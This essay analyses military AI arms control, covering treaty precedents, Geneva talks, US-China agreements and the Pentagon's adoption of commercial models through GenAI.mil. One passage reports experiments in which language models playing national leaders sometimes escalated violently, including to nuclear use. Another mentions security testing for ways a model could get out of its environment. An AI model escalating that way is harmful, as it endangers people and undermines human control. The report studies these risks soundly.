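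The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but France and China refused to join, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980. The treaty reduced fallout but did very little to slow the arms race, since the superpowers moved their tests underground, which the treaty allowed, and carried out more of them than before.

Blinding lasers are probably the closest parallel to AI. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, so nobody could ban the technology itself. In 1995 states instead banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company had recently offered one for sale, and the US Army had been working on portable lasers that could damage eyes. The ban has no inspections. It has lasted mainly because such weapons did little for armies that rifles or smoke couldn't, and because a state that used them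 widely would leave many blinded survivors as evidence.

### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and it failed badly. The United States had already given up its programme in 1969, having concluded that it hardly needed biological weapons when it had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also did genuine work on vaccines. The same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines or weapons, so even a visitor might not have known what a plant was for.

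In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Some Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating as well.

In these cases, a condition that favored limits could make up for one that didn't. Battleships were valuable, but they were easy to see and only five countries were involved. Nobody could inspect all the world's lasers, but few armies badly wanted to use them to blind people. Biological weapons had neither advantage, since they were easy to hide and one of the treaty's most powerful members wanted them. A few well-known cases can't prove a general rule, but the game theory predicts the same pattern.

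Military AI covers several of these situations. Software that lets a drone find its own target is valuable in war and easy to hide, and dozens of countries and armed groups could use it, so the prospects for a ban look worse than they were for germ weapons. The prospects look better for a ban on letting computers decide to launch nuclear missiles, because doing so would endanger the country that allowed it and only nine states have such missiles. Training the largest AI models falls in between. It could be extremely valuable, but few countries can do it, and it requires enormous buildings full of specialised chips.

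### Why software is hard to inspect

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors could distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside. A 1987 treaty banned one, the SS-20, but not the other, the SS-25. The missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, which gave off different patterns of neutrons, so inspectors could tell them apart with a radiation detector, without opening them. Both governments could trust the reading because any trained expert could check it.

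Nobody has a detector like that for AI. A model is a file containing billions of numbers, and reading them doesn't reveal what the model will do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to work out what the numbers mean, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the field's methods can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even a perfect inspection would be out of date as soon as an army installed an update. Armies also have a reason to refuse inspection, since a rival who could study a drone's targeting software would learn how to fool it.

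Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, add that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, and there would be no change in any inventory for an inspector to find. They conclude that it is impossible to see enough of a rival's AI to verify a treaty. (A footnote discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section that contains this argument.)

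As an objection to inspecting models, this is convincing. But a treaty could set limits on things that are easier to observe.

States could regulate conduct, for example by promising that a person will approve every attack on people, whatever software the weapon runs. Investigators could look for violations afterwards in recordings, wreckage and the weapon's logs. If a drone changed targets while jamming had cut its radio link, nobody could have approved the new target. Such evidence would often be incomplete, and a government could forge its logs, so it would be better at exposing a regular practice than a single violation. Rules of conduct have worked between rivals before. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other, including a rule against simulating attacks. They gave up no ships and accepted no inspectors, but each side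 knew at once when the other had broken a rule, and dangerous encounters became less common.

Inspectors could also count deployed systems. This is feasible for large uncrewed ships and aircraft, which need ports and runways, but nearly impossible for small drones, which Ukraine now makes by the million, largely from commercial parts. Counting also would not reveal what software the systems run. Hardware limits could still be useful where the hardware itself makes a weapon dangerous. For example, states could ban putting nuclear warheads on uncrewed aircraft.

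Large computing sites are the most promising places to inspect for limiting the most capable models. Training such a model takes a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, and its power lines and cooling equipment are visible from space. Very few companies can make the chips, so governments could track where they go. Inspectors could then check the number of chips at a site, and the records of their use, against the owner's declaration.

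Dodge and Hochberg argue that inspections or ceilings could not work even for computing power and electricity, but they recommend slowing China by controlling the machines and components used to make advanced chips. If the United States can track that equipment well enough to keep it from a rival, inspectors could probably track some of it too, although finding every hidden chip would be much harder.

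Better training methods would gradually weaken a limit of this kind, because developers would need fewer chips for the same result. It would also do almost nothing to restrict drones, because a program that recognises tanks needs very little computing power to train and can run on a cheap chip inside the drone.

Fujimoto and Benz suspect it is too early for AI arms control. Governments developed nuclear weapons, which changed over decades, but private companies lead in AI, and the technology can change before a negotiation ends. For now, they recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce danger through openness and contact without changing either side's forces.

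### The talks in Geneva

The ban on blinding lasers is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. For more than ten years, its members have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so any member can block one.

Large majorities in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, want rules on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 countries, including the United States, voted for a resolution on these weapons, while Russia voted against it. A year later the United States joined Russia in voting against a similar resolution, which still passed with 164 votes. These resolutions aren't binding. China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban, but it defines the weapons so narrowly that the ban might not cover any real ones. For example, its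 definition only includes weapons that can't be switched off once launched.

The UN Secretary-General had called for a treaty by 2026. In early September, a CCW expert group agreed on a report. Diemer (2026), in *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»*, described this as a first success, with the agreement of 130 states. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called the report heavily watered down.

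The decisive meeting was the CCW's review conference in November. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening Monday. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. Løvold describes how delegates then weakened the text. By Thursday evening they had put all its important parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and overnight it became an "instrument".

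At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write this instrument. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states will decide whether to make it legally binding only after it is drafted. The United States had argued for voluntary norms, and Russia had argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to one.

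Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made a treaty mandate impossible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The critics have the better case, because states agreed to continue existing talks and the United States and Russia can each still veto a binding rule. However, the group is now supposed to produce an instrument, and a non-binding text could later become the basis of a treaty.

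Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on landmines did that in the 1990s, and more than 160 countries joined their treaty, though the United States, Russia and China did not. Such restraint can depend heavily on politics. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five of the European members that border Russia decided they might need landmines, and had left the treaty by early 2026.

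### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China made their first agreement on military AI in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The agreement is a statement rather than a treaty, with no way to check compliance, and it doesn't cover the computers that might advise a president or warn of an attack.

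The promise was easy to make because neither leader is likely to want a machine that could start a nuclear war. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. Most of the models escalated violently on rare occasions, sometimes with nuclear weapons. Even a government that cares only about its own survival has good reason not to let such systems decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

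Donald Trump and Xi went further on communication when they met in Washington in September 2026. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Each government published its own version of the agreement, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The wording is almost the same, but the White House wrote "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, and Beijing wrote "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

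It is unclear how the incident channel would work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. Seven weeks later, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026), the two governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel would also help only if both sides answered it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

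The most ambitious agreement is also the hardest to describe precisely. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Bessent also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". The Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that week.

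Neither government appears to have published a text of this agreement, and China describes the meeting differently. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), has the same sentence and adds that Trump proposed cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy. Neither report mentions military decisions.

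The Chinese reports also describe human control as something Xi called for, not something the leaders agreed on. They do record one agreement, to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". So China has neither contradicted Bessent nor confirmed the agreement he described. In 2024, by contrast, both governments reported the promise about nuclear weapons.

Even in Bessent's account, it is unclear what the leaders promised. A rule for "any" military decision would cover a drone choosing between two trucks, while a rule for "major" actions might cover only the order to begin an operation and let machines select every target after that. The United States could comply with the second version without changing the Pentagon's AI strategy. The action plan could resolve this by putting the promise in writing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit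 in Miami.

### Do arms races simply follow politics?

Many strategists think this diplomacy should start with political conflicts rather than weapons. The best-known was Colin Gray, who called a 1972 article "The Arms Race Is About Politics" and a later book *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail*. In Gray's view, states arm because they are in conflict. Arms control therefore faces a paradox, because enemies who badly need limits are too hostile to agree on any that matter, while states that could easily agree don't need them.

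Dodge and Hochberg apply this to AI. They think American and Chinese aims for the world order are fundamentally at odds, and that China is planning to invade Taiwan. They argue that Beijing favours AI agreements partly because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would hold American companies to the rules while the Communist Party let Chinese ones ignore them. They add that China is behind in the most capable models and in chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They cite Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, as a precedent because it helped some countries towards a bomb.

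The second reason depends on the first. If both countries really stopped, the one ahead would keep its lead, much as the naval ratio of 1922 preserved the British and American advantage over Japan. China would gain from a pause only if it could cheat undetected. The argument therefore depends on how well an agreement can be verified. Undetected cheating is a serious risk for a ban on targeting software, and a much smaller one for a limit on giant data centres. Atoms for Peace is a weak comparison because it spread a technology, while most proposals for AI would restrict one.

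In AEI's *A Summit That Distracted from Global Conflict’s Future* (2026), Hal Brands calls the latest meeting, in Shenzhen, "ridiculous" and describes great-power competition as "unrelenting".

Much evidence supports Gray's view. Japan left the naval treaties when it wanted an empire more than it wanted limits. The last treaty capping American and Russian nuclear warheads expired in February 2026, four years into the war in Ukraine. But the atmospheric test ban and a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow both came in the same summer, at one of the most hostile moments of the Cold War. They addressed dangers that both governments wanted to avoid even while preparing to fight each other, and they neither ended the rivalry nor were meant to. A rule that keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions would serve the same purpose.

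Even partial limits count against the strong form of the inevitability claim, which is that no effective restraint is possible. They are weaker evidence against the claim that states will keep competing over military AI, because nobody has yet limited a weapon as useful, cheap and easy to hide as a self-targeting drone.

Gray's theory doesn't make a race inevitable either. If arms races follow political conflicts, they can end when the conflicts do. The United States and the Soviet Union made their deepest cuts in nuclear weapons as the Cold War was ending, when neither expected the other to attack. If Gray is right, the future of a military AI race between the United States and China depends less on what inspectors can see than on whether the two countries can avoid a war over Taiwan.

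## Why expect commercial AI to move readily into military use?

Governments could limit military AI more easily if armed forces developed it themselves in a few closed laboratories. Much advanced Cold War technology depended on military money. In 1962 the US government bought nearly every integrated circuit (a complete electronic circuit on one chip) that American companies made, mainly for missiles and the Apollo programme. These orders helped lower the price, civilian buyers followed, and by 1968 the government's share had fallen below 40 percent.

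### From spin-off to spin-on

Satellite navigation took longer to reach civilians. The Pentagon developed GPS in the 1970s and, according to The Next Web (2025), deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, when it stopped and civilian accuracy improved about tenfold. By then, civilian technology was also moving into military use. During the 1991 Gulf War, American forces ran short of military GPS receivers and bought thousands of civilian ones, and the Pentagon temporarily gave everyone the accurate signal so that its own troops could use it.

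Changes in who pays for research explain much of the shift from spin-off to spin-on. National Science Foundation figures show that in 1964 the federal government funded about 67 percent of American research and development and business about 31 percent. Business overtook the government around 1980, and by 2022 business funded about 76 percent and the federal government about 18 percent. The federal share fell because business spending grew much faster, and the federal government is still the largest funder of basic research. A lot of the business spending goes on things an army can't use, such as drug trials.

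In AI, the balance is tilted even more heavily toward industry. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, writes that industry leads AI development and has reportedly invested over $250 billion. The largest American cloud companies alone spent more than $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, according to Bego's paper for the think tank Chatham House, *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026).

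Military AI budgets are much smaller. The Pentagon requested about $53 billion for AI in 2027, and Congress has approved almost none of that request. Even the full amount would be less than a fifth of what those cloud companies spent in 2025. The figures aren't quite comparable, since most of the companies' data centres serve ordinary customers. Still, no defence ministry could match that spending, so adapting commercial models looks far cheaper than building rivals to them.

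American officials have held a similar view for years. Bego describes a fear in both parties that the US military can't make full use of the country's technology companies while China makes better use of its own. The Obama administration created the Defense Innovation Unit to help technology companies sell to the Pentagon, and each administration since has expanded it.

### Why a general model should be easy to adapt

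Earlier military AI usually did one job. To build software that could find vehicles in drone footage, engineers needed people to label thousands of images, and the program could do nothing else. A large language model has learned from a very wide range of text, code and often images, so it can summarise a maintenance report or write a short program without further training.

If a commercial model lacks specialised knowledge, an army can give it documents instead of retraining it. In a method called retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of manuals for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. The model can then answer from a manual it never saw in training.

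Much military work also resembles civilian work. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person familiar with how OpenAI's customers use its products, who said that most of this work is unclassified, routine and document-heavy, in areas like personnel, logistics and contracting. A model that helps a company draft a contract will probably help an army draft one too.

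AI models also cost almost nothing to copy, because even a frontier model that cost a fortune to train is a file. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes a pilot project with image analysts in the Brazilian Air Force. The researchers ran their models in Portuguese on a single workstation with a laptop graphics card, using the air force's own manual. Bego reports that China's military has used DeepSeek's models in some of its experiments with drone autonomy.

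Running the copies can be expensive, though. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that the spread of AI into everything "scares me", mainly because there isn't enough computing capacity. He wants the department to match the size of the model to the task (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). So the argument from cheap copying is stronger for a small model on a laptop than for a frontier model serving millions of people.

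Finally, many soldiers and officials already use chatbots at home, so they need less training than they would for a new radar. When the Pentagon added ChatGPT to its platform, it advertised a "familiar commercial experience". Military customers also benefit because millions of other customers have already paid for improvements and found mistakes.

### What the Pentagon has bought

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps rather than just answering questions. Doug Matty, the department's AI chief at the time, said that using commercial products would speed up the adoption of advanced AI in warfighting, intelligence and business systems (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The Pentagon didn't say which missions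 the companies would support.

The most visible result of the commercial approach is GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. Before that, the department relied on what James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, called "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. About 80,000 people were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. GenAI.mil had a million users in just over a month and almost 1.7 million by early July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini at the end of August. ChatGPT had first gone through months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

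Later figures are harder to interpret because they seem to conflict. On 22 September, Mazol said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used the platform, and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. Two days later, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* a weekly figure larger than Mazol's total. Mazol may have repeated an old total, or the weekly figure may count some people more than once. If Mazol's total was up to date, growth had almost stopped since July.

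Officials have also pushed people to use it. On the day of the launch, workers saw a pop-up on their computers with the words "I want YOU to use AI". Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, told DefenseScoop (2026) that department leaders were "cattle-driving" everything in GenAI.mil. Rapid uptake under this pressure is weaker evidence of usefulness than it would be if people had started using the tool unprompted.

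### What people do with GenAI.mil

Most of the known uses are office work. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, gives the example of filling out travel forms. Other users analyse markets for purchasing officials, manage supply chains or search defence policy documents.

In March 2026 the department added Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets people build AI assistants, or agents, by describing what they want. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports that workers built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks. Some of the most popular agents write drafts of after-action reports, which record the lessons of an exercise or operation, or of staff estimates of what an operation will require. Others describe the contents of images. A person is supposed to check each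 draft.

People used the agents less than their number might suggest. By mid-April the agents had run for 1.1 million sessions, each being one use of one agent by one person. The rate was then about 180,000 sessions a week, or fewer than two per agent. Use may have dropped after the initial excitement, since 1.1 million sessions in under five weeks averages more than 220,000 a week. Many agents were probably experiments that their makers tried once or twice.

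Some of the work is closer to operations. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that is streamlining the work of the 82nd Airborne Division and XVIII Airborne Corps.

### Has anyone measured the benefit?

Officials say AI saves a lot of time. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours, instead of the 200 hours of staff time it would otherwise take. Glassman recalled a short-staffed team that used GenAI.mil for another report to Congress and called it the best they had written in five years, but he didn't identify the report. The Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO (2026), says users have cut "many tasks from months to days".

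The officials offered no study to support these claims. Rogelberg (2026) concludes in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that it is still unclear whether the work is any good. Michael's comparison may also leave out the time it takes to check a draft, which matters for a report that Congress will rely on. *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, from the Mack Institute at the Wharton business school, puts the productivity gain at up to 17 percent, but describes it as potential.

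Better evidence comes from Air Force experiments in battle planning, which tested other tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that algorithms in one experiment produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, although some of the plans were wrong. In January, Breaking Defense (2026) reported better results from a later experiment. People took about 19 minutes to produce their options, and 48 percent of those options were viable and tactically valid. The machines were up to 90 percent faster, and 97 percent of the best machine's options were viable and tactically valid.

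The difference is large, but the comparison is between the best machines and people in general, rather than the best people. The figures also come from the Air Force's own account, and a plan that looks valid in an experiment has not been tested against an enemy.

In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division describe using AI during an exercise at the Army's training centre in Louisiana. They write that a tool turned a transcript of the staff's discussion into a first draft of an operations order in 30 minutes. The staff produced three complete orders during the exercise, each in about 23 hours. Faster orders help because they give the units below more time to prepare, but only if the plan is sound. The officers were also describing a method they had introduced themselves.

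The Brazilian project is designed to make a more direct comparison. Four analysts wrote a report on a target from an image, using only ordinary tools and the manual, and then rated how demanding the work was. The researchers plan to repeat this with the AI assistant but haven't yet. No public study appears to have made such a comparison for GenAI.mil.

### Commercial technology in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence that commercial technology can enter combat quickly. In February 2022 a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Elon Musk for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and the first terminals arrived two days later. Ukrainian troops have used it to share drone video and direct artillery. Both armies flew small quadcopters that the Chinese company DJI made for photographers, even after DJI suspended business in both countries that April. Kropyva, a mapping program that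 volunteers had written for ordinary tablets, helped Ukrainian gunners work out where to aim.

Very little of this was AI. Starlink is a communications link, Kropyva relied mainly on maps and ballistics, and people watching video feeds flew the drones. AI became more important later, largely because jamming can cut a drone's radio link near the target, leaving the pilot unable to steer. Software that recognises and follows an object in the camera's view lets the pilot choose a target before the link fails, and the drone then flies the last stretch by itself.

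Both armies also have drones that can attack without a person's permission, but Bego warns against overstating how autonomous most of them are. Bego says AI in drone warfare mainly helps pilots lock on to targets and get round Russian jamming. These programs are very different from the chatbots on GenAI.mil. The war in Ukraine is therefore strong evidence of ready transfer for cheap hardware and communications, fairly good evidence for target-tracking software, and hardly any evidence for frontier models.

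Ukraine is also an unusual case because it was fighting for survival and let companies test and sell new equipment with few restrictions. Bego cites reports that Ukrainian drones and AI systems routinely outperform those from Western companies. If so, contact with the front may have mattered more than a strong commercial technology industry. An army at peace would have trouble reproducing that contact.

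### What investors expect

Bego's paper describes a boom in dual-use and defence technology, in which venture-backed start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. Private investment in defence as a whole exceeded $48 billion in 2025. Bego's only source for these estimates is a PitchBook report dated August 2025, before either period had ended, so they warrant some caution. Venture capital investment in the European Union's dual-use AI companies rose by around 80 percent between 2024 and 2025, from a low base.

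By one estimate that Bego cites, large technology companies signed Pentagon contracts worth $53 billion between 2018 and 2022. Governments hope that AI will ease staff shortages, save money and bring advantages in battle. The prospect of years of high military spending attracts companies and investors.

The paper also predicts some return to spin-off. If governments pay for military AI, the resulting skills and products could help civilian companies, particularly in countries that can't compete with American or Chinese spending. Bego's example is South Korea, which has brought its large corporations into military production and gained a successful export industry.

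Bego says that the paper doesn't assess how useful AI is on the battlefield. The investment figures show that investors expect armed forces to buy a lot of AI, but armed forces may do that whether or not it works well. Venture capital funds also expect many of the companies they back to fail.

### Verbruggen's challenge

In a 2019 article on civilian innovation and autonomous weapons, Maaike Verbruggen questions the assumption that advances in commercial AI lead directly to such weapons. Verbruggen distinguishes obtaining a civilian technology from putting it to military use, and argues that both are harder than people tend to think.

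An army may struggle to obtain commercial AI because the companies that make it don't want its business. Military contracts may be too small to justify the paperwork, and defence officials and civilian engineers work differently and seldom know each other. Some engineers also refuse to work on weapons. In 2018 Google's managers were willing to take part in Project Maven, but employee protests led the company to withdraw.

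Even if the army obtains the technology, it has to bring it up to military standards and develop the functions that have no civilian market. A company that makes self-driving cars, for instance, has no reason to write software that decides whether a person is a soldier or when to fire. A summary from Utrecht University quotes Verbruggen as saying that engineers can't just take a finished program, "change the names of a few variables and add a machine gun to it". Engineers also need data from war, which is hard to collect and label and doesn't reliably predict what will happen in the next battle.

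The difficulties vary by country. Israel has compulsory military service, and Verbruggen reports that 90 percent of its technology workers are veterans, so engineers and soldiers understand each other's needs. In China, the boundary between public and private is blurred, so cooperation works very differently than in the United States. Verbruggen concludes that civilian innovation expands what is technically possible but does not automatically spread autonomous weapons, and that governments can still regulate them effectively.

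Part of this argument is out of date. By 2026 several large American technology companies were openly taking part in Project Maven, and there was far more money to attract others. In 2019 nobody could buy a general model that handled language, code and images as well as today's models do.

Verbruggen's point about adaptation has held up better. The success of GenAI.mil doesn't refute it, because a program that drafts reports isn't a weapon. Ukraine is harder to reconcile with it, because within a few years of the invasion engineers there turned commercial parts into drones that could follow a target by themselves. But someone still had to write the targeting software and keep changing it as Russian jamming improved, which is the kind of military work Verbruggen had in mind.

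### Access, use and effectiveness

People who argue that commercial AI transfers readily to military use often cite the number of users. GenAI.mil gives about 3 million people access to commercial models, but access only means that a person can open the tool. *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*, an Air Force Life Cycle Management Center report on a training workshop, says access "is not the same as fluency". Researchers at the General Services Administration, a civilian agency, found that about 65 percent of employees never used its chatbot during the study. In a survey, more than half of those who said they hadn't used it had tried other AI tools, so figures for one platform can also understate how many people use AI.

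Military use of a tool doesn't prove that the tool helps. According to the Army War College, XVIII Airborne Corps kept experimenting with Donovan, a commercial AI platform, although it wasn't good enough for the tasks. The programme that paid for the licences couldn't pay to fix the problems. Log-in counts alone could have made this look like successful adoption. Chapa and Cantu (2025) judged in *Human-Machine Planning* that "enthusiasm has outpaced results" in both industry and the military.

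A military unit becomes more effective when it gets better at something that matters in war, such as moving supplies sooner, losing fewer people or acting before the enemy can respond. Saving time on travel forms could contribute to that if soldiers spent the extra hours training, but those hours could also go to more paperwork.

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to the whole department at once, which made the gain harder to measure because it left no comparable group without access. But Mazol says that frontier models will also go on the department's secret and top-secret networks. If units received the models at different times, in random order, the Pentagon could compare how units with and without them performed in the same exercises.

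## What has to happen before a commercial model is useful to a military?

The Pentagon announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, but staff couldn't use it there until 31 August. According to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026), federal agencies had already been using ChatGPT since at least January 2025. The Pentagon needed a separate, secure version, which it approved only for unclassified work.

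A model that helps soldiers choose targets needs much more work before it is useful. The table lists the main steps from purchase to use in an operation. The steps overlap, and an army may have to repeat several of them whenever the software changes or the enemy adapts.

| Step | What goes in | Who usually decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A defined need, money, terms on data and price | Contracting officers and the office that wants the tool | The terms are too vague to enforce, or the price is too high |
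| Accreditation | Secure servers, security documents, simulated attacks | The official responsible for the network | Approval takes months or covers only low levels of secrecy |
| Access to military data | Documents, images, sensor recordings | The unit or agency that holds the data | The data don't exist, or the holder won't share them |
| Adaptation | Military examples, engineers' time | The programme office and the company | The model does well in a demonstration but badly on real tasks |
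| Connection to sensors and command software | Shared data formats, access to other companies' systems | The owners of each system | Systems from different makers can't exchange data |
| Running with poor communications | Smaller models, chips and power on the vehicle | The programme office | The software stops working when the enemy jams the link |
| Test and evaluation | Realistic trials, data the company hasn't seen | Military testers and senior officials | The trials leave out conditions that occur in war |
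| Training and organisation | Instructors, exercises, new procedures | Commanders and the heads of each service | People ignore the tool or trust it too much |

### How ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil

OpenAI already had a contract when the Pentagon made its announcement, as one of the four AI companies that won agreements in July 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) calls these "other transaction agreements", which fall mostly outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rules for ordinary government purchases. They let officials negotiate terms closer to those of a commercial sale and can spare companies from setting up special accounting systems for the government, but they also risk reducing transparency and accountability.

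Such agreements can save a lot of time. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which point they are no longer buying anything innovative. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit uses other transaction agreements for prototypes and aims to award them within 60 to 90 days.

Accreditation took longer. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI promised in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) a custom version that would run in an approved government cloud. DefenseScoop noted that the Pentagon's announcement gave no date. In June, Mohammed Husain, who works on cybersecurity projects at OpenAI, said he expected a launch in early July. ChatGPT launched about eight weeks later than he had expected, 203 days after the February announcement. Grok, which the Pentagon had promised for "early 2026", arrived the same day.

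A former defence official who had taken part in such tests told Tucker the process was "arduous". Engineers have to find enough computing capacity, keep track of each user's security conditions, assemble the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask it. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds this environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker might get into it or the model might get out of it. Tucker doesn't explain the delay from July, so it isn't clear how much of it was due to security testing and how much to other problems, such as a shortage of computing capacity.

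The Pentagon grades cloud services by "Impact Level", and ChatGPT has reached level 5, which Vincent describes as the highest for sensitive but unclassified data. Secret data require level 6, so a version of ChatGPT for secret networks would need further approval.

ChatGPT's entry took almost seven times the 30 days that Hegseth's strategy allows for new models. The comparison is a little unfair because the first version of a product needs a new environment, which later versions may be able to reuse. A fairer test would be how long the Pentagon takes to replace this version with OpenAI's next one.

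The other steps were fairly easy because the job is office work. Users can supply their own documents, and the Department of War says they can build "custom GPTs", which are versions of the chatbot with their own instructions and reference files. The tool doesn't need a connection to a radar or a weapon. If it drafts a bad memo, the person who requested it can correct it before anyone acts on it.

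OpenAI says that data from GenAI.mil stay in the government's environment and that it doesn't use them to train its public or commercial models. This protects military information, but it means OpenAI can't improve those models with soldiers' conversations the way it can with many civilian customers' conversations.

ChatGPT also depends on a good connection to a large data centre. Tucker reports that OpenAI considers it a poor fit for combat partly for this reason, and that officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon said they didn't want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. The platform is therefore good evidence of how long it takes to bring a chatbot into military offices, but not of how long the same company would need to bring a model to the front line.

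### Buying too quickly and paying too much

Rushing a contract before defining requirements can make it harder for a military to hold companies to what it needs. The Pentagon first funded Project Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the software as soon as possible. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the Maven programme that GAO examined, said they then couldn't hold companies to the weekly deliveries they needed. The agency is adding performance requirements before it awards follow-on contracts. Maven's managers also tested products through small contracts with several companies before making a larger purchase.

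Ownership was also a problem. If the government doesn't secure the right to use and share its data, or to let another company work on the software, it can end up dependent on the original supplier. Maven's officials met for two days with lawyers and contracting staff to work out what rights they needed, and said afterwards that they still wanted more training on the subject.

Price is an even simpler obstacle. The Army wanted AI to improve targeting on the XM-30, its planned infantry combat vehicle, and received proposals that included licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. For the whole fleet, the fees would have come to more than $500 million a year, on top of the cost of the vehicles. The Army rejected the proposals and is looking for a cheaper kind of licence.

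An army with only one suitable supplier may therefore have to pay a high price for a model, even if the model costs little to copy. Officials from the Army's Project Linchpin, which builds shared infrastructure for AI, added that government buyers often budget for training a model but forget the computing power it will need for years afterwards.

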